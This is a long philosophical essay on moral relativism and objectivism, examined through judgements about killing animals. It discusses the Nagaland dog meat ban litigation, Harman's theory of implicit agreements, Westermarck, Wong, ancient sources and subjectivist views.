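# Moral relativism and whether judgements about killing animals can be objective

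## What relativists and objectivists disagree about

Moral relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group or person. Its main rival, objectivism, is the view that some moral judgements are true for everyone, and that a person can justify them to anyone reasonable and informed. Philosophers usually debate this using examples of how people treat one another, such as slavery, polygamy or the disposal of the dead. Killing animals for food, sport, ritual or research is a less common example and in some ways a harder one, because people who agree about most of human morality still disagree about it, and because animals play no part in setting the standards people judge by.

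One example is a butcher who kills a dog and sells the meat. The U.S. Congress' *Dog and Cat Meat Trade Prohibition Act of 2018* (2018) was a bill to stop people from knowingly slaughtering a dog or cat for human consumption. A ban to that effect became law that December as part of a farm statute, and is now in the U.S. Code as *Prohibition on slaughter of dogs and cats for human consumption* (2021). In Nagaland, a state in north-eastern India, many people eat dog. The state government banned the trade in July 2020, after an appeal by the politician and animal rights activist Maneka Gandhi drew more than 125,000 supporters, according to DW's *Indian state bans sale of dog meat* (2020). Three traders challenged the ban in court. Opponents said it overlooked the Naga tribes' constitutional right to keep their customary law and social practices, according to Scroll.in's *Gauhati HC quashes Nagaland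 government order banning dog meat*.

In June 2023 the Gauhati High Court struck the ban down because the official who issued it had no authority to do so and the legislature had passed no law on the matter. Morung Express' *Nagaland* reports the judge's remark that Nagas still seem to treat eating dog as "an accepted norm", while people in other parts of India would find it "unthinkable". The judge did not decide the case on that ground, or on whether killing the dog is wrong. Mokokchung Times' *Gauhati HC split on dog meat ban appeals in Nagaland* (2026) reports that two appeal judges disagreed with each other in April 2026, which left the legal position unsettled. The philosophical dispute is about what, if anything, could make "the butcher did wrong" or "the butcher did nothing wrong" true.

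### Diversity, relativism and tolerance

People use the word "relativism" for at least three claims, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies differ deeply and widely in their moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) also requires the disagreements to be much more significant than any agreements, so disagreement about one dog is not enough to establish it. Moral relativism, as defined above, concerns truth or justification rather than what people believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* adds a clause that most relativists would accept, that nobody can prove one standpoint objectively superior to the others. Without this clause, someone could hold that every moral judgement is true only relative to a standpoint and still insist that one standpoint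 is demonstrably the best. The demand for tolerance is a moral demand that people not interfere with others' actions when those actions are based on moral judgements they reject, at least where reasoning cannot settle the matter.

Descriptive relativism does not entail moral relativism. People have held very different views about how human beings came to exist, and it does not follow that there is no correct account. Objectivists do need to explain why so many societies have missed the moral truth, if they have, and they can point to ignorance, habit, fear and self-interest. If that explanation turned out to be poor in a particular case, it would be evidence against objectivism but not a refutation. Relativists mostly accept this and argue from the stronger premise that some of the disagreement is fundamental, meaning that it would remain even if both sides had the facts right and reasoned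 well. Whether disagreement about animals is fundamental is partly an empirical question, and we cannot answer it by listing customs.

Moral relativism does not entail tolerance either. A society's moral code, the set of moral standards its members accept, might require them to stop the slaughter of dogs wherever it happens. Interfering in Nagaland would then be right relative to that code, and a relativist has no neutral standard by which to call it wrong. On the relativist's own account, the judgement "people ought to be tolerant" is true in some societies and possibly false in others. Objectivists can think a practice is wrong and also think that outsiders should leave it alone. Some relativists try to restore a link to tolerance by adding a moral principle, but the case for tolerance then depends in large part on that principle.

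### Whose standards count

"Relative to some group or person" leaves two questions open. The standards might be those of a society (cultural relativism) or of a single person (individual relativism, also called subjectivism). They might also belong to the person making the judgement (appraiser relativism) or to the person whose act is being judged (agent relativism). Relativists such as the social scientist Edward Westermarck and the philosopher Gilbert Harman have answered these questions in their own ways.

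Suppose a campaigner in Delhi judges that a butcher in Kohima, the capital of Nagaland, was wrong to kill a dog. The table gives the condition under which that judgement is true.

| | Appraiser relativism | Agent relativism |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural | The moral code of the campaigner's society forbids the killing | The moral code of the butcher's society forbids the killing |
| Individual | The campaigner's own standards forbid the killing | The butcher's own standards forbid the killing |

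If agent relativism is right and Naga standards permit the killing, the campaigner is mistaken, and so is anyone else who condemns this butcher. There is one correct verdict on the act, though the verdict on a butcher elsewhere might differ. On appraiser relativism, which is the more common position, the same sentence can be true when the campaigner says it and false when the butcher does. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* (2009) sets out an obvious objection with an example about abortion: if two people make judgements that contradict each other, a theory on which both are valid seems to endorse a contradiction. The usual reply is that the judgements contain a hidden reference to a framework, just as "it is raining" and "it is not raining" can both be true if the speakers are in different places. This removes the contradiction,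 but two people who report the weather in different towns are not disagreeing, whereas the campaigner and the butcher certainly think they are.

Cultural and individual relativism treat dissenters differently. Some people in Nagaland do dissent from the dog meat trade. DW reports that the photographs behind Gandhi's appeal came from a local animal rights group. *Three Nagaland Dog Meat Wholesalers Quit Trade, Surrender 18 Dogs* (Pathak, 2026) reports that three wholesalers left the trade in July 2026 and gave up their last 18 dogs, many of which were adopted by families in Nagaland. If the code of Naga society permits the killing, cultural relativism implies that a Naga who condemns her society's butchers is wrong. Under the appraiser form of individual relativism, her judgement can still be correct. Few philosophers hold individual relativism, however, because it seems to reduce to the idea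 that whatever a person believes to be right is right.

### The other positions

Objectivists hold that moral judgements are ordinarily true or false without qualification, that some of them are true, and that people can sometimes justify them by evidence open to any reasonable, informed person. Moral realists also hold that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes or agreements. Someone who thinks cruelty to dogs is wrong because all rational people would agree to forbid it is an objectivist but not a realist.

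One can also reject objective moral facts without being a relativist. Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe facts, so the campaigner who calls the killing wrong is doing something closer to booing than to reporting what a code contains. Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, think that people who make moral judgements are trying to state objective facts, but that there are no such facts. They therefore think the campaigner's judgement is false, and no truer relative to Delhi than to Kohima, and that the butcher's claim to have a moral right to kill the dog is also false.

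### The hunter and the shopper

Suppose a hunter in the high Arctic, where no crops grow, kills a seal to feed a family, and a shopper in a city buys pork although the store also sells beans and bread. Many people would say that the hunter does nothing wrong and that the shopper does, or at least that the shopper has more to answer for. An objectivist can accept both verdicts, because they follow from a single principle that applies to everyone: it is wrong to kill an animal, or to pay someone else to, if you can eat adequately without it. If a well-stocked, affordable grocery opened beside the hunter's camp, killing the next seal would be wrong by the same principle. An objectivist who rejects this principle for a rival one can still give different verdicts in different places.

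Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, makes the general point with duller cases. Jack ought to pay George ten dollars and Mary ought not, because Jack borrowed the money. Drivers ought to keep left in England and right in France, because everyone ought to drive on the side that law and custom designate. Harman then states what a relativist about people's obligations has to claim. For some pair of people, A and B, and some moral demand D, four conditions must hold together:

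1. D binds A.
2. D does not bind B.
3. B is not exempt from morality altogether: at least one moral demand binds B.
4. No further demand applies to both A and B and explains, given how their situations differ, why D binds only A.

Let A be the shopper, B the hunter, and D the demand not to eat meat. If the principle about adequate food is correct, the first three conditions hold but the fourth fails, because that principle is the further demand the fourth rules out. In a relativist case, both people would live in the same city and have the same groceries available, but one would come from a society that regards animals as there to be eaten and the other from a society in which every killing needs a justification. A relativist of this kind says that only the second person has a duty to buy the beans, and that no deeper principle binding on both explains why.

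Customs can themselves be part of the situation, as the driving example shows, so objectivists can accept more local variation than their critics tend to allow. Where neighbours keep dogs as members of the family, killing one for meat may horrify them in a way it would not elsewhere. A universal duty to avoid causing needless distress would then count against the killing there, but hardly at all in a town without that custom. Harman considers a view he takes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, that an act is wrong for a person if the principles of that person's society imply that it is wrong. He doubts that this is clearly a form of relativism, since "follow the code of your own society" looks like one more moral principle for everyone. To distinguish their view from an objectivism that includes this principle, agent relativists have to deny that any such universal demand lies behind the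 local ones, which Harman thinks they can do coherently.

### Pain, killing and use

"It is wrong to eat dogs" can stand for several judgements, and people who reject one of them may accept another.

The judgement that it is wrong to cause an animal pain concerns how its life or death feels to it. This judgement applies to any sentient animal, meaning one that can have experiences that feel good or bad, but it doesn't by itself count against a death the animal never notices. The judgement that killing an animal painlessly is wrong requires a further reason, such as the loss of the life the animal would otherwise have had. Someone may also object to using animals at all, as food, tools or merchandise, even where nobody hurts or kills them, as when a farmer shears a well-kept sheep for wool and leaves it to die of old age. Conversely, a vet who puts down a healthy stray kills it without using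 it. These objections often rest on the animal's moral standing, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake and that people can wrong it, but they can have other grounds. For example, a person might oppose the dog meat trade because of its effects on the butchers or the neighbours.

Laws on dog meat show that judging whether it is wrong to kill an animal is different from judging why or how it is killed. The American ban prohibits killing a dog for its meat, even instantly, but does not stop shelters from killing unwanted dogs. In the Nagaland case, Lokmat Times reported, the court acknowledged that the handling of dogs for slaughter was not entirely hygienic or in line with slaughterhouse rules, but held that this did not support a blanket ban. Bad handling is a reason to change how the dogs are handled, but a different argument is needed to show that nobody should kill them.

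A person can be a relativist about some of these judgements and an objectivist about others. Someone could think it objectively wrong to hurt a dog for fun but regard the rule against eating dogs as a local custom, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Separating the judgements also helps show whether two sides really disagree. Kakati (2023), in *Elephant in the Room*, describes the dispute over the Nagaland ban as a war of words between animal rights activists and defenders of cultural rights. If the activists mainly mean that the trade is cruel, and the defenders mainly mean that eating dog is a legitimate part of Naga life, both could be correct even if relativism is false.

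### Two ancient texts

The dispute is old, and killing animals was an early example in it. In *Rhetoric (Excerpts)* (2012, translated by Michael Pakaluk), Aristotle distinguishes the law that a group lays down for its own members from a law that accords with nature and is common to everyone, even people who have no association or agreement with one another. His examples of the second kind come from Antigone, who defends the burial of her brother against a prohibition in Sophocles' play, and the earlier philosopher Empedocles, who taught that one must kill no living thing. According to Aristotle, Empedocles held that this ban lawfully binds everyone, rather than being just for some and unjust for others. W. Roberts's translation agrees in substance, describing an "all-embracing law" that stretches unbroken over the earth. Aristotle cites the ban to illustrate a kind of law, and the passage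 does not show that he accepted it.

Some five centuries later, the Pyrrhonian sceptic Sextus Empiricus used food customs for the opposite purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* describes the sceptic's skill as finding an equal and opposing argument for every argument, until one suspends judgement and, with luck, becomes tranquil. In the third book of the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus reports that a Jew or an Egyptian priest would sooner die than eat pork, that a Libyan thinks it most impious to taste mutton, and that some Syrians will not eat dove. He writes that eating dog is sinful "to us", but that some Thracians reportedly do it and perhaps the Greeks once did; a physician named Diokles prescribed hound's flesh for certain patients. Sextus argues that rules about forbidden foods are matters of convention, because everyone would observe them in the same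 way if they existed by nature. He adds that even apparent agreement would not prove that a rule exists by nature, because some people unknown to us may disagree.

Reference works disagree about whether Sextus Empiricus was a relativist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he appears to have embraced a form of moral relativism, and he does describe customs as "convention and relative". The Stanford entry on relativism counts him as a sceptic, which fits his conclusion better, because he suspends judgement about whether anything is good or bad by nature, whereas a relativist would say that dog-eating is right for the Thracians. In *Mediterranean peoples*, which gives the text in a modernised version of R. G. Bury's translation, Harland (2022) warns that some of the practices Sextus attributes to foreign peoples, including incest and human sacrifice, have a highly questionable connection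 with what those peoples did.

Sextus's argument is weak where it claims that everyone would observe a natural rule. Empedocles lived among people who sacrificed and ate animals, and he said that the law bound them anyway. He was talking about whom the law binds, and Sextus about who keeps it, so the Thracians are not a counterexample. Their practice does make it fair to ask how Empedocles could know that he was right and they were wrong, which is the question a sceptic most wants to press. But much of Sextus's list has little to do with wronging animals. Worshippers offer a pig to Herakles but not to Sarapis, and a goat to Artemis but not to Asklepios, and in the same passage he mentions cults that forbid garlic, mint and parsley.

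## Cultural relativism: a society's moral code as the standard

Sextus Empiricus saw the variety of customs as a reason to suspend judgement, but cultural relativists think that custom can settle whether the butcher in Kohima did wrong. Anthropologists made this view popular in the first half of the twentieth century, and philosophers have since developed more careful versions. Animals are an awkward case for most of these versions, because people work out a moral code among themselves.

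### The anthropologists and Westermarck

The American sociologist William Graham Sumner gave an early version of cultural relativism in *Folkways* (1906). He argued that people find ways to meet their needs by trial and error, that these become customs, and that the customs acquire moral force once people believe the group's welfare depends on them. Since ideas of right and wrong come from this process, he thought, nobody has an independent idea of right to test the customs against. Ruth Benedict, a student of the anthropologist Franz Boas, argued in "Anthropology and the Abnormal" (1934) that "it is morally good" has in practice meant much the same as "it is habitual". In 1947, during the United Nations debate about universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that there is no way to show that one culture's values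 are better than another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anthropologists were never unanimous about this, and some have since become advocates of human rights.

The case for cultural relativism is strongest as an argument about how people acquire their standards. A campaigner who finds dog meat revolting and mutton ordinary learned both reactions while growing up, as the butcher learned his, and any proof either offers will probably rest on something else they learned the same way. But this doesn't explain why anyone ought to follow those standards. If a Naga asks why she ought to follow Naga custom, telling her that it is Naga custom doesn't answer her question.

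Westermarck wrote a philosophical defence of relativism and also surveyed how peoples regard animals, in a chapter of *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906–8). Some hunters beg the pardon of a bear they have killed, ancient Athenians thought it wrong to kill a plough ox, Zoroastrians protect dogs, and Jains try not to kill even insects. Westermarck traced such customs to mixed motives, including fear of the dead animal's spirit, the animal's usefulness, religious belief and sympathy.

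In *Ethical Relativity* (1932), Westermarck argued that moral judgements rest on emotions of approval and disapproval, which resemble gratitude and anger except that people feel them impartially. Custom shapes these emotions, but because emotions cannot be true or false, he concluded that no moral judgement is objectively true. He granted that many moral disagreements come from differences in knowledge or religious belief. Others come from differences in how far people's sympathy extends, and he thought reasoning could not settle how far it ought to extend. On this theory, people can feel moral emotions towards an ox as easily as towards a child, even though the ox takes no part in human institutions, but whether the ox has any protection depends on what people happen to feel.

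### Harman's implicit agreements

Harman's theory, first published in a 1975 paper, tries to explain why a moral code binds the people whose code it is. *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015), the Spanish edition of that paper, presents the theory as a claim about logical form. A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without a comparison. Harman thinks that "it was wrong of him to do that" is incomplete in the same way and needs an agreement to complete it.

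The theory covers only what Harman calls inner judgements, which are judgements that a person ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of that person to do it. It does not cover judgements that someone is evil, that an institution is unjust, or that an event is terrible. Harman illustrates the difference with a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting only members of the "family" and has orders to kill a bank manager, Ortcutt. We can call this man a criminal and send the police after him. But saying it would be wrong of him to kill Ortcutt implies that he has a reason not to, and Harman thinks he may have none. Harman assumes that reasons for action come from a person's goals, desires and intentions, and sets aside without argument the Kantian view that reason alone can motivate.

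Harman writes the moral "ought" as a four-place relation, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C, the best reasons support A's taking course of action D. Every theory needs a place for C, since a man ought to attend a council meeting considering his promise, but ought to be at a funeral considering that he is the only living relative. The relativism comes from M, which speakers usually leave unstated because they assume that they share it with the agent and the audience. They can also speak from attitudes they don't hold, as when someone tells a friend that a Christian ought to turn the other cheek and then announces a plan to hit back.

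Finally, Harman hypothesizes that M consists of intentions to keep an agreement, in which each member of a group intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. The agreement requires no ceremony, and a habit can count as an intention. As evidence, Harman points out that most people treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. They think, for example, that a surgeon must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Bargaining would produce this difference, but sympathy alone would not obviously do so. Everyone, rich or poor, strong or weak, gains from a rule against harming one another. But under a strong rule of mutual aid, the rich and strong would do most of the helping and get little back, so people settle for a weak one.

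On Harman's theory, if the butcher in Kohima has never been party to any understanding that protects dogs, the campaigner in Delhi misuses language when she says that he ought not to have killed one. She can still say that it is terrible for dogs to die this way, or that the trade is unjust. The theory mainly rules out the claim that the butcher had a reason to spare the dog and ignored it. Harman declines to say whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

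In the 1978 paper, Harman uses cruelty to animals as an example. He argues that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or fail to accept it only because of ignorance, poor reasoning or some mental defect. Middle-class Americans accept a demand not to inflict needless suffering on animals. The Hopi, a Native American people whom Richard Brandt had studied, apparently did not accept so strong a demand, and Harman thinks it plausible that neither ignorance nor irrationality explains this. If so, the demand applies to the Americans but not to the Hopi. The facts about the Hopi are open to dispute. Even if Harman has them right, his conclusion depends on his premise about when a moral demand applies to people, which many philosophers, including some relativists, reject.

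Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, gives a simpler explanation of why it seems odd to tell the gangster that he ought not to kill. Telling a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian is senseless because a car cannot respond to reasons, but the gangster can. If someone tells him that he ought to get on with killing Ortcutt, he understands and probably agrees, and if that sentence makes sense then its denial should too. Telling him not to kill is pointless because he won't listen, but a pointless remark can still be true. The same kind of remark can also have a point when it is addressed to somebody else. "He ought not to have killed that dog" might persuade a customer to leave a butcher's shop without buying anything, whatever the butcher thinks. Lomasky's explanation seems better than Harman's because it accounts for the oddness of lecturing the gangster without letting people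 escape a moral demand by being callous enough.

### Creatures that cannot agree

The idea that justice is an agreement, and that animals have no part in it, goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. According to the thirty-second of his *Principal Doctrines*, there is no justice or injustice with respect to animals that could not make agreements not to harm one another, and the same holds for peoples who could not or would not make them. His successor Hermarchus applied this to slaughter. His argument survives because the vegetarian philosopher Porphyry set it out in the first book of *On Abstinence* before answering it. Hermarchus held that early lawgivers banned murder because this made everyone safer. He argued that killing dangerous animals also made people safer, and that even sheep and cattle would become a burden if they multiplied unchecked. He thought it would have been good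 to extend justice to animals if people could make pacts with them as they do with one another, but that creatures without reason cannot share in law.

The Epicureans thought that just arrangements vary from place to place, but that justice everywhere consists in what is useful to people in their dealings with one another, so they were not straightforwardly relativists. On their view, no society could make a pact with animals, so animals are excluded from justice everywhere.

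Barry similarly concludes in *Why Not Noah's Ark?* that, on any theory that treats morality as a practice of mutually advantageous restraint, people can have no direct obligation not to make animals suffer. People can train some animals to observe limits, and benefit from doing so, but Barry thinks it anthropomorphic to regard this as the animals' side of a bargain.

Harman accepts that concern for animals does not come from any agreement with them, and explains it by coherence. People adjust their intentions to make them more consistent and less arbitrary, and a plan to avoid cruelty to people but not to animals looks arbitrary. But people also want to satisfy their desires and to change their existing plans as little as possible. Harman thinks this is why their attitudes to animals are weak and wavering, and why they use animals in ways they would not use one another. The theory implies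 that the shopper choosing between pork and beans ought to buy the beans only if her dislike of cruelty, made coherent, outweighs her taste for pork and her habit of buying it. A neighbour who shares her dislike of cruelty but enjoys pork more might have no such duty.

He compares animals with slaves in a society whose moral understanding contains nothing against slavery. Coherence counts a little against treating people differently according to their birth, but inertia and the masters' desires may count for more. Unlike animals, though, the slaves can organise and threaten to revolt, which can make it rational for the masters to accept a wider agreement.

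The lecture slides *What are we arguing about?* (2005) give a blunter version of Harman's account, in which people may abuse animals because animals take no part in the bargaining. The slides also describe much moral argument as disguised bargaining, in which reformers hint that they might withdraw their consent and urge others to do the same. People can bargain this way on behalf of animals. The philosopher Andrew I. Cohen argues that the parties to a contract can agree to norms that give some animals moral standing, though he expects them to favour humans and to discount the welfare of some or all animals. An animal's protection then depends on how many of the parties care about it and how hard they bargain for it.

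Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, doubts that bargaining explains even which humans are protected. Infants have very little bargaining power, yet people count infanticide as a serious harm. Harman could reply that coherence protects infants, and he does credit coherence with much of the change in attitudes since the time when people accepted infanticide. But a pig has about as much bargaining power as a baby, so bargaining power cannot explain why people eat pigs but protect babies. The explanation must lie in what adults care about, which brings Harman's theory close to Westermarck's.

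Lomasky also argues that discovering a bargain behind a moral belief tends to weaken the belief. If the duty to help is weak only because the poor could not get a better deal from the rich, people who learn this have less reason to think that helping matters less than not harming. People who learn that pigs lack protection because pigs cannot revolt might well react the same way. Harman answered that this reaction presupposes that relativism is false. Lomasky agrees, but points out that Harman was recommending relativism as the best explanation of people's moral intuitions, so he cannot discard the intuitions that don't fit.

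### Several true moralities

David Wong, in *Natural Moralities* (2006), defends pluralistic relativism, the view that more than one morality is true but not all are. Wong thinks that morality has two functions, which are to make cooperation possible by regulating conflicts of interest and to help individuals order their own motives and live worthwhile lives. These functions, together with facts about human nature, limit what an adequate morality can contain. For example, people are self-interested but also inclined to return good for good, so an adequate morality needs some norm of reciprocity. People must also be able to accept it without being deceived, which counts against a code that keeps some of them down by spreading falsehoods about them. Within these limits, societies may rank values such as individual rights and community differently, and no single ranking is correct. Wong's evidence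 includes the experience of understanding another way of life well enough to see why reasonable people would choose it, and becoming less sure that one's own is uniquely right.

These limits give pigs very little protection. A society can keep pigs in crates and still cooperate perfectly well. Reciprocity might support some consideration for a guard dog or an ox that pulls a plough, but a pig fattened for slaughter has done nothing that people feel bound to repay. The requirement of a worthwhile life concerns human lives, so it protects pigs only where cruelty to them makes people callous, and customers who never see the slaughter may not become much more callous. The ban on falsehoods protects pigs somewhat more, because it undermines any code that justifies slaughter by claiming that animals feel no pain. But a code still passes this test if its adherents admit that pigs suffer and rank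 the pleasure of eating them higher.

Wong has also written about a story in the *Mengzi*, an early Confucian text, that illustrates the gap. A king cannot bear the frightened look of an ox on its way to sacrifice, and orders his servants to use a sheep instead. Mengzi tells the king that this shows he is capable of compassion, and that he should extend it to his people. An adequate morality in Wong's sense requires a ruler to do something like that, but does not require him to spare the sheep. Wong's theory does allow a society to adopt much stricter rules. The moralities of a Jain community and of a pork-eating community whose members cooperate and flourish could both be true.

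According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. David Velleman reaches relativism by a different route. He draws on ethnography and history to argue that communities construct different types of action for their members to perform. He holds that people's reasons arise from the need to make sense to one another, so no reasons are independent of a community's perspective. Killing a goat might be a sacrifice in one village, a day's work on a ranch, and murder to an animal rights group. On Velleman's view, these people lack a common set of action types to disagree about, though their ways of dealing with the basic themes of morality are still incompatible. This may fit sacrifice, which an outsider can easily misunderstand, but it fits killing less well. The villager, the rancher and the activist all know that someone has cut the throat of a live goat, and that is what the activist objects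 to.

### Which society's code

Suppose a Naga student living in Delhi has joined an animal rights group, and goes home for a feast at which her family serves dog. The rule "follow the code of your society" does not settle what she should do. In *Relativism*, Kagan distinguishes the view that you are bound by the code of the society you belong to from the view that you are bound by the code of the place where you are. He thinks most relativists mean the first, but it leaves a problem for people who belong to several groups, such as an American who is also a Hindu and a member of the Mob. The relevant group could be the largest, the smallest or the one the person most identifies with, and Kagan sees no obvious answer.

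Harman says people typically accept more than one morality, so he does not have to pick one. Conflicting judgements about someone like Antigone can both be true, each relative to a morality she accepts. Likewise, the student ought to refuse the dog relative to one morality and ought to eat with her family relative to another. This is coherent, and perhaps true to how she feels, but she still has to decide whether to eat.

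A society may also be divided on a moral question. Kagan compares a moral code to the grammar of Mexican Spanish, which exists because a large enough majority of speakers agree about most of it. Where a society has no such consensus, he suggests, a relativist could hold either that the question has no moral answer or that whatever the code does not forbid is permissible. In a country where people are split over eating meat, the second option makes eating it permissible, and it would become wrong only if a large majority came to agree that it was.

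### The vegetarian dissenter

James Rachels objected in *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986) that, if cultural relativism were true, people could tell whether an act is right just by checking their society's standards. A vegetarian in a meat-eating country who thinks eating meat is wrong would then seem to be mistaken by definition.

Relativists can avoid part of this. Kagan notes on their behalf that a whole society may misunderstand its own code, so a reformer who seems to attack the code is really correcting a common mistake about it. Harman's theory allows this too. He imagines a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts slavery, although other parts of their moral understanding imply that nobody should own slaves. A myth that slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. Similarly, a vegetarian can argue that her neighbours already condemn needless suffering, and that they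 eat pork only because they have convinced themselves that pigs hardly suffer or that people need the meat. Many arguments for vegetarianism take this form. If she is right about the pigs and the meat, she may be right about the code even though nearly everyone else misunderstands it.

A more radical vegetarian thinks that the code itself is mistaken, and would be even if her neighbours were perfectly consistent. Kagan's second suggestion is that such a reformer says something false, which may become true if she changes enough minds, much as a grammatical mistake can catch on and become correct. The analogy is imperfect, because someone who breaks a rule of grammar does not claim that people who follow it are wronging anyone. The vegetarian claims that her neighbours wronged the pigs they killed last year. If the code in force at the time determines whether the killing was wrong, changing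 minds later cannot make her claim true.

Harman describes a further option, a morality with only one member. Some pacifists say that it would be wrong for them to take part in killing and bad that others do, but they won't say that the others act wrongly. Many vegetarians talk about meat this way. This option doesn't help those who mean, as Empedocles did, that nobody may kill animals.

Vegetarians who are relativists face a problem too. *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, an unsigned seminar note, examines a later formulation of relativism on which moral claims are true or false relative to a framework, while frameworks are neither true nor false. A vegetarian's framework might include the claim that it is wrong to kill animals for food. On a deflationary theory of truth, calling a claim true adds nothing to making it. Anyone who accepts this claim must therefore also accept that it is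 true, and can no longer say that frameworks are neither true nor false. A relativist can avoid this by adopting a more demanding theory of truth, but then has to say which one, and according to the note, Harman had not.

### Whether better treatment can be progress

In 1835 the British Parliament outlawed bull-baiting, until then a popular entertainment. Most people now would call that moral progress. *Moral Progress: Recent Developments* (Sauer et al., 2021) mentions the growing animal rights movement, alongside the abolition of slavery, as a change that might count as progress. Rachels argued that a cultural relativist cannot call such changes progress in the ordinary sense. Progress means replacing something with something better, and if each period's code is the standard for that period, there is no standard by which the later code is better. On this view, a society can improve only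 by coming closer to ideals it already has.

That may be enough for some changes. Harman thinks that coherence constantly pushes people to widen their agreements and drop arbitrary distinctions, and he cites changed attitudes to foreigners and to people whom Europeans once called savages. The English of 1835 already disapproved of some cruelty to animals, so they could have seen the ban as an improvement by their own standards. But coherence does not always help animals. Opposing an earlier bill against bull-baiting in 1802, William Windham complained to Parliament that it would take away a sport of the poor while leaving the rich their hunting. Members could have removed the inconsistency by banning both or by permitting both. Under Harman's rule that people make the smallest change that will satisfy them, they would often permit both.

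Relativists can also point to changes in factual belief. If people stop tormenting animals because they have learned how much animals feel, they have corrected a factual error, and relativism allows for such errors. Wong can add that some codes serve cooperation and human flourishing better than others. By that standard, the ban would be progress if, for example, it made the English less brutal to one another, but the benefit to the bulls would not count.

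A relativist can also judge the past by present standards. "Banning bull-baiting was progress" is then true when a person today says it, because today's code condemns baiting. But this would make almost any lasting change in values count as progress to the people who came after it. If a later generation brought baiting back and came to approve of it, they could just as truly call that progress. Some relativists accept this, and reply that insisting on a standard above all the codes assumes that objectivism is true. That is a fair reply to anyone who offers moral progress as proof of objectivism. It will not satisfy those who think the ban was an improvement because of what baiting did to the bulls, since the bulls' pain would be the same whichever code people accepted.

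## Individual relativism: a person's own attitudes as the standard

Under cultural relativism, a vegetarian who thinks her society's whole moral code is mistaken is wrong until enough people in her society agree with her. Individual relativism avoids this by making her own attitudes the standard, but it is difficult to do this without making her right about everything.

### Simple subjectivism

In the simplest version, someone who says "killing pigs is wrong" means "I disapprove of killing pigs". This makes each person close to infallible in moral judgements. If the speaker is sincere and knows her own mind, she does disapprove of killing pigs, so what she says is true. A butcher who sincerely says there is nothing wrong with killing pigs also speaks the truth.

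People don't treat their own moral judgements this way. Suppose a man eats pork for years believing that pigs feel nothing, then learns that they do, gives it up, and says he was wrong to think killing pigs was fine. Simple subjectivism implies that his earlier judgement was true when he made it, because he didn't disapprove then, and that his only mistake was about what pigs feel. A woman can know exactly how she feels about killing pigs and still wonder whether it is wrong, but if the theory were right, knowing her feelings would answer the question. The theory also implies that if a pill took away her disapproval, she could truthfully say that killing pigs is not wrong, though nothing would have changed for the pigs.

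### Cheese and yoghurt

The philosopher Peter Carruthers attacks a closely related theory, which he calls strong subjectivism, in *Moral Argument and Moral Theory*, the first chapter of his book *The Animals Issue* (1992). Strong subjectivism holds that moral judgements directly express attitudes or feelings, so that "hurting animals is wrong" is a bit like "I dislike cheese". If the comparison were right, arguing about whether hurting animals is wrong would be as foolish as trying to argue someone out of a dislike of cheese, and only rhetoric could change anyone's mind.

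Carruthers answers that people feel bound to reconcile their moral beliefs but not their tastes. Someone may think that abortion is always wrong, even to save the mother's life, and that the Allies were right to blanket-bomb German cities. She will feel uncomfortable when a friend points out that both seem to involve killing innocents for some further purpose. She may find a way to reconcile the two beliefs, but she will feel that she has to try. Nobody who likes yoghurt but dislikes cheese feels uneasy on hearing that both are dairy products. Attitudes to animals resemble moral beliefs in this respect. People who are horrified by dog meat but order bacon usually offer some explanation when asked about the difference, and a bad explanation embarrasses them.

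This is a good argument against the comparison with cheese, but it doesn't establish that reasoning would lead everyone to the same answer, as Carruthers grants. He describes a weak subjectivism, on which a person's moral judgements depend in the end on her basic attitudes. On this view, reasoning can correct many of her judgements, but two people may start from different basic principles and have no rational way to choose between them. He adds that they could hardly ever know they had reached that point, because some further comparison might still move one of them. The wish for consistency also doesn't settle which belief a person should give up, as the debate over bull-baiting showed. Carruthers himself favours a modest objectivism, and argues later in the book, on contractualist grounds, that animals lack moral standing.

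### Sentiments and considered values

Other forms of individual relativism, such as the one Jesse Prinz defends in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), allow for more error than simple subjectivism does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prinz holds that an action is wrong if and only if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it, and that the truth of the judgement is relative to the person who makes it. A sentiment here is a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as guilt and anger. If a visitor to a slaughterhouse retches at the smell and calls the work wrong, but has no such disposition towards it, her judgement is false. If she does have the disposition, her judgement is true, and so is that of a slaughterman who approves of the work and calls it right.

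Westermarck also based moral judgements on emotions, but concluded that none of them is objectively true. Prinz holds instead that they can be relatively true, and argues that this view fits best with empirical studies linking moral judgement to emotion. The studies support his claim that moral judgements are based on emotions better than his account of their truth. Judgements of danger are linked to fear, and people who had never felt fear might never make them, but whether a cliff is dangerous does not depend on anybody's fear.

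Another refinement sets the standard by what a person would value if she knew all the facts and her values were consistent. On this view, the man who thought that pigs feel nothing was wrong about killing them all along if he would have disapproved of it had he known that they do feel. Defenders of such views have to choose carefully the conditions under which a person's values set the standard. Someone who works for years on a slaughter line learns a great deal about how pigs die but may also go numb, and few people would treat the numbness as insight.

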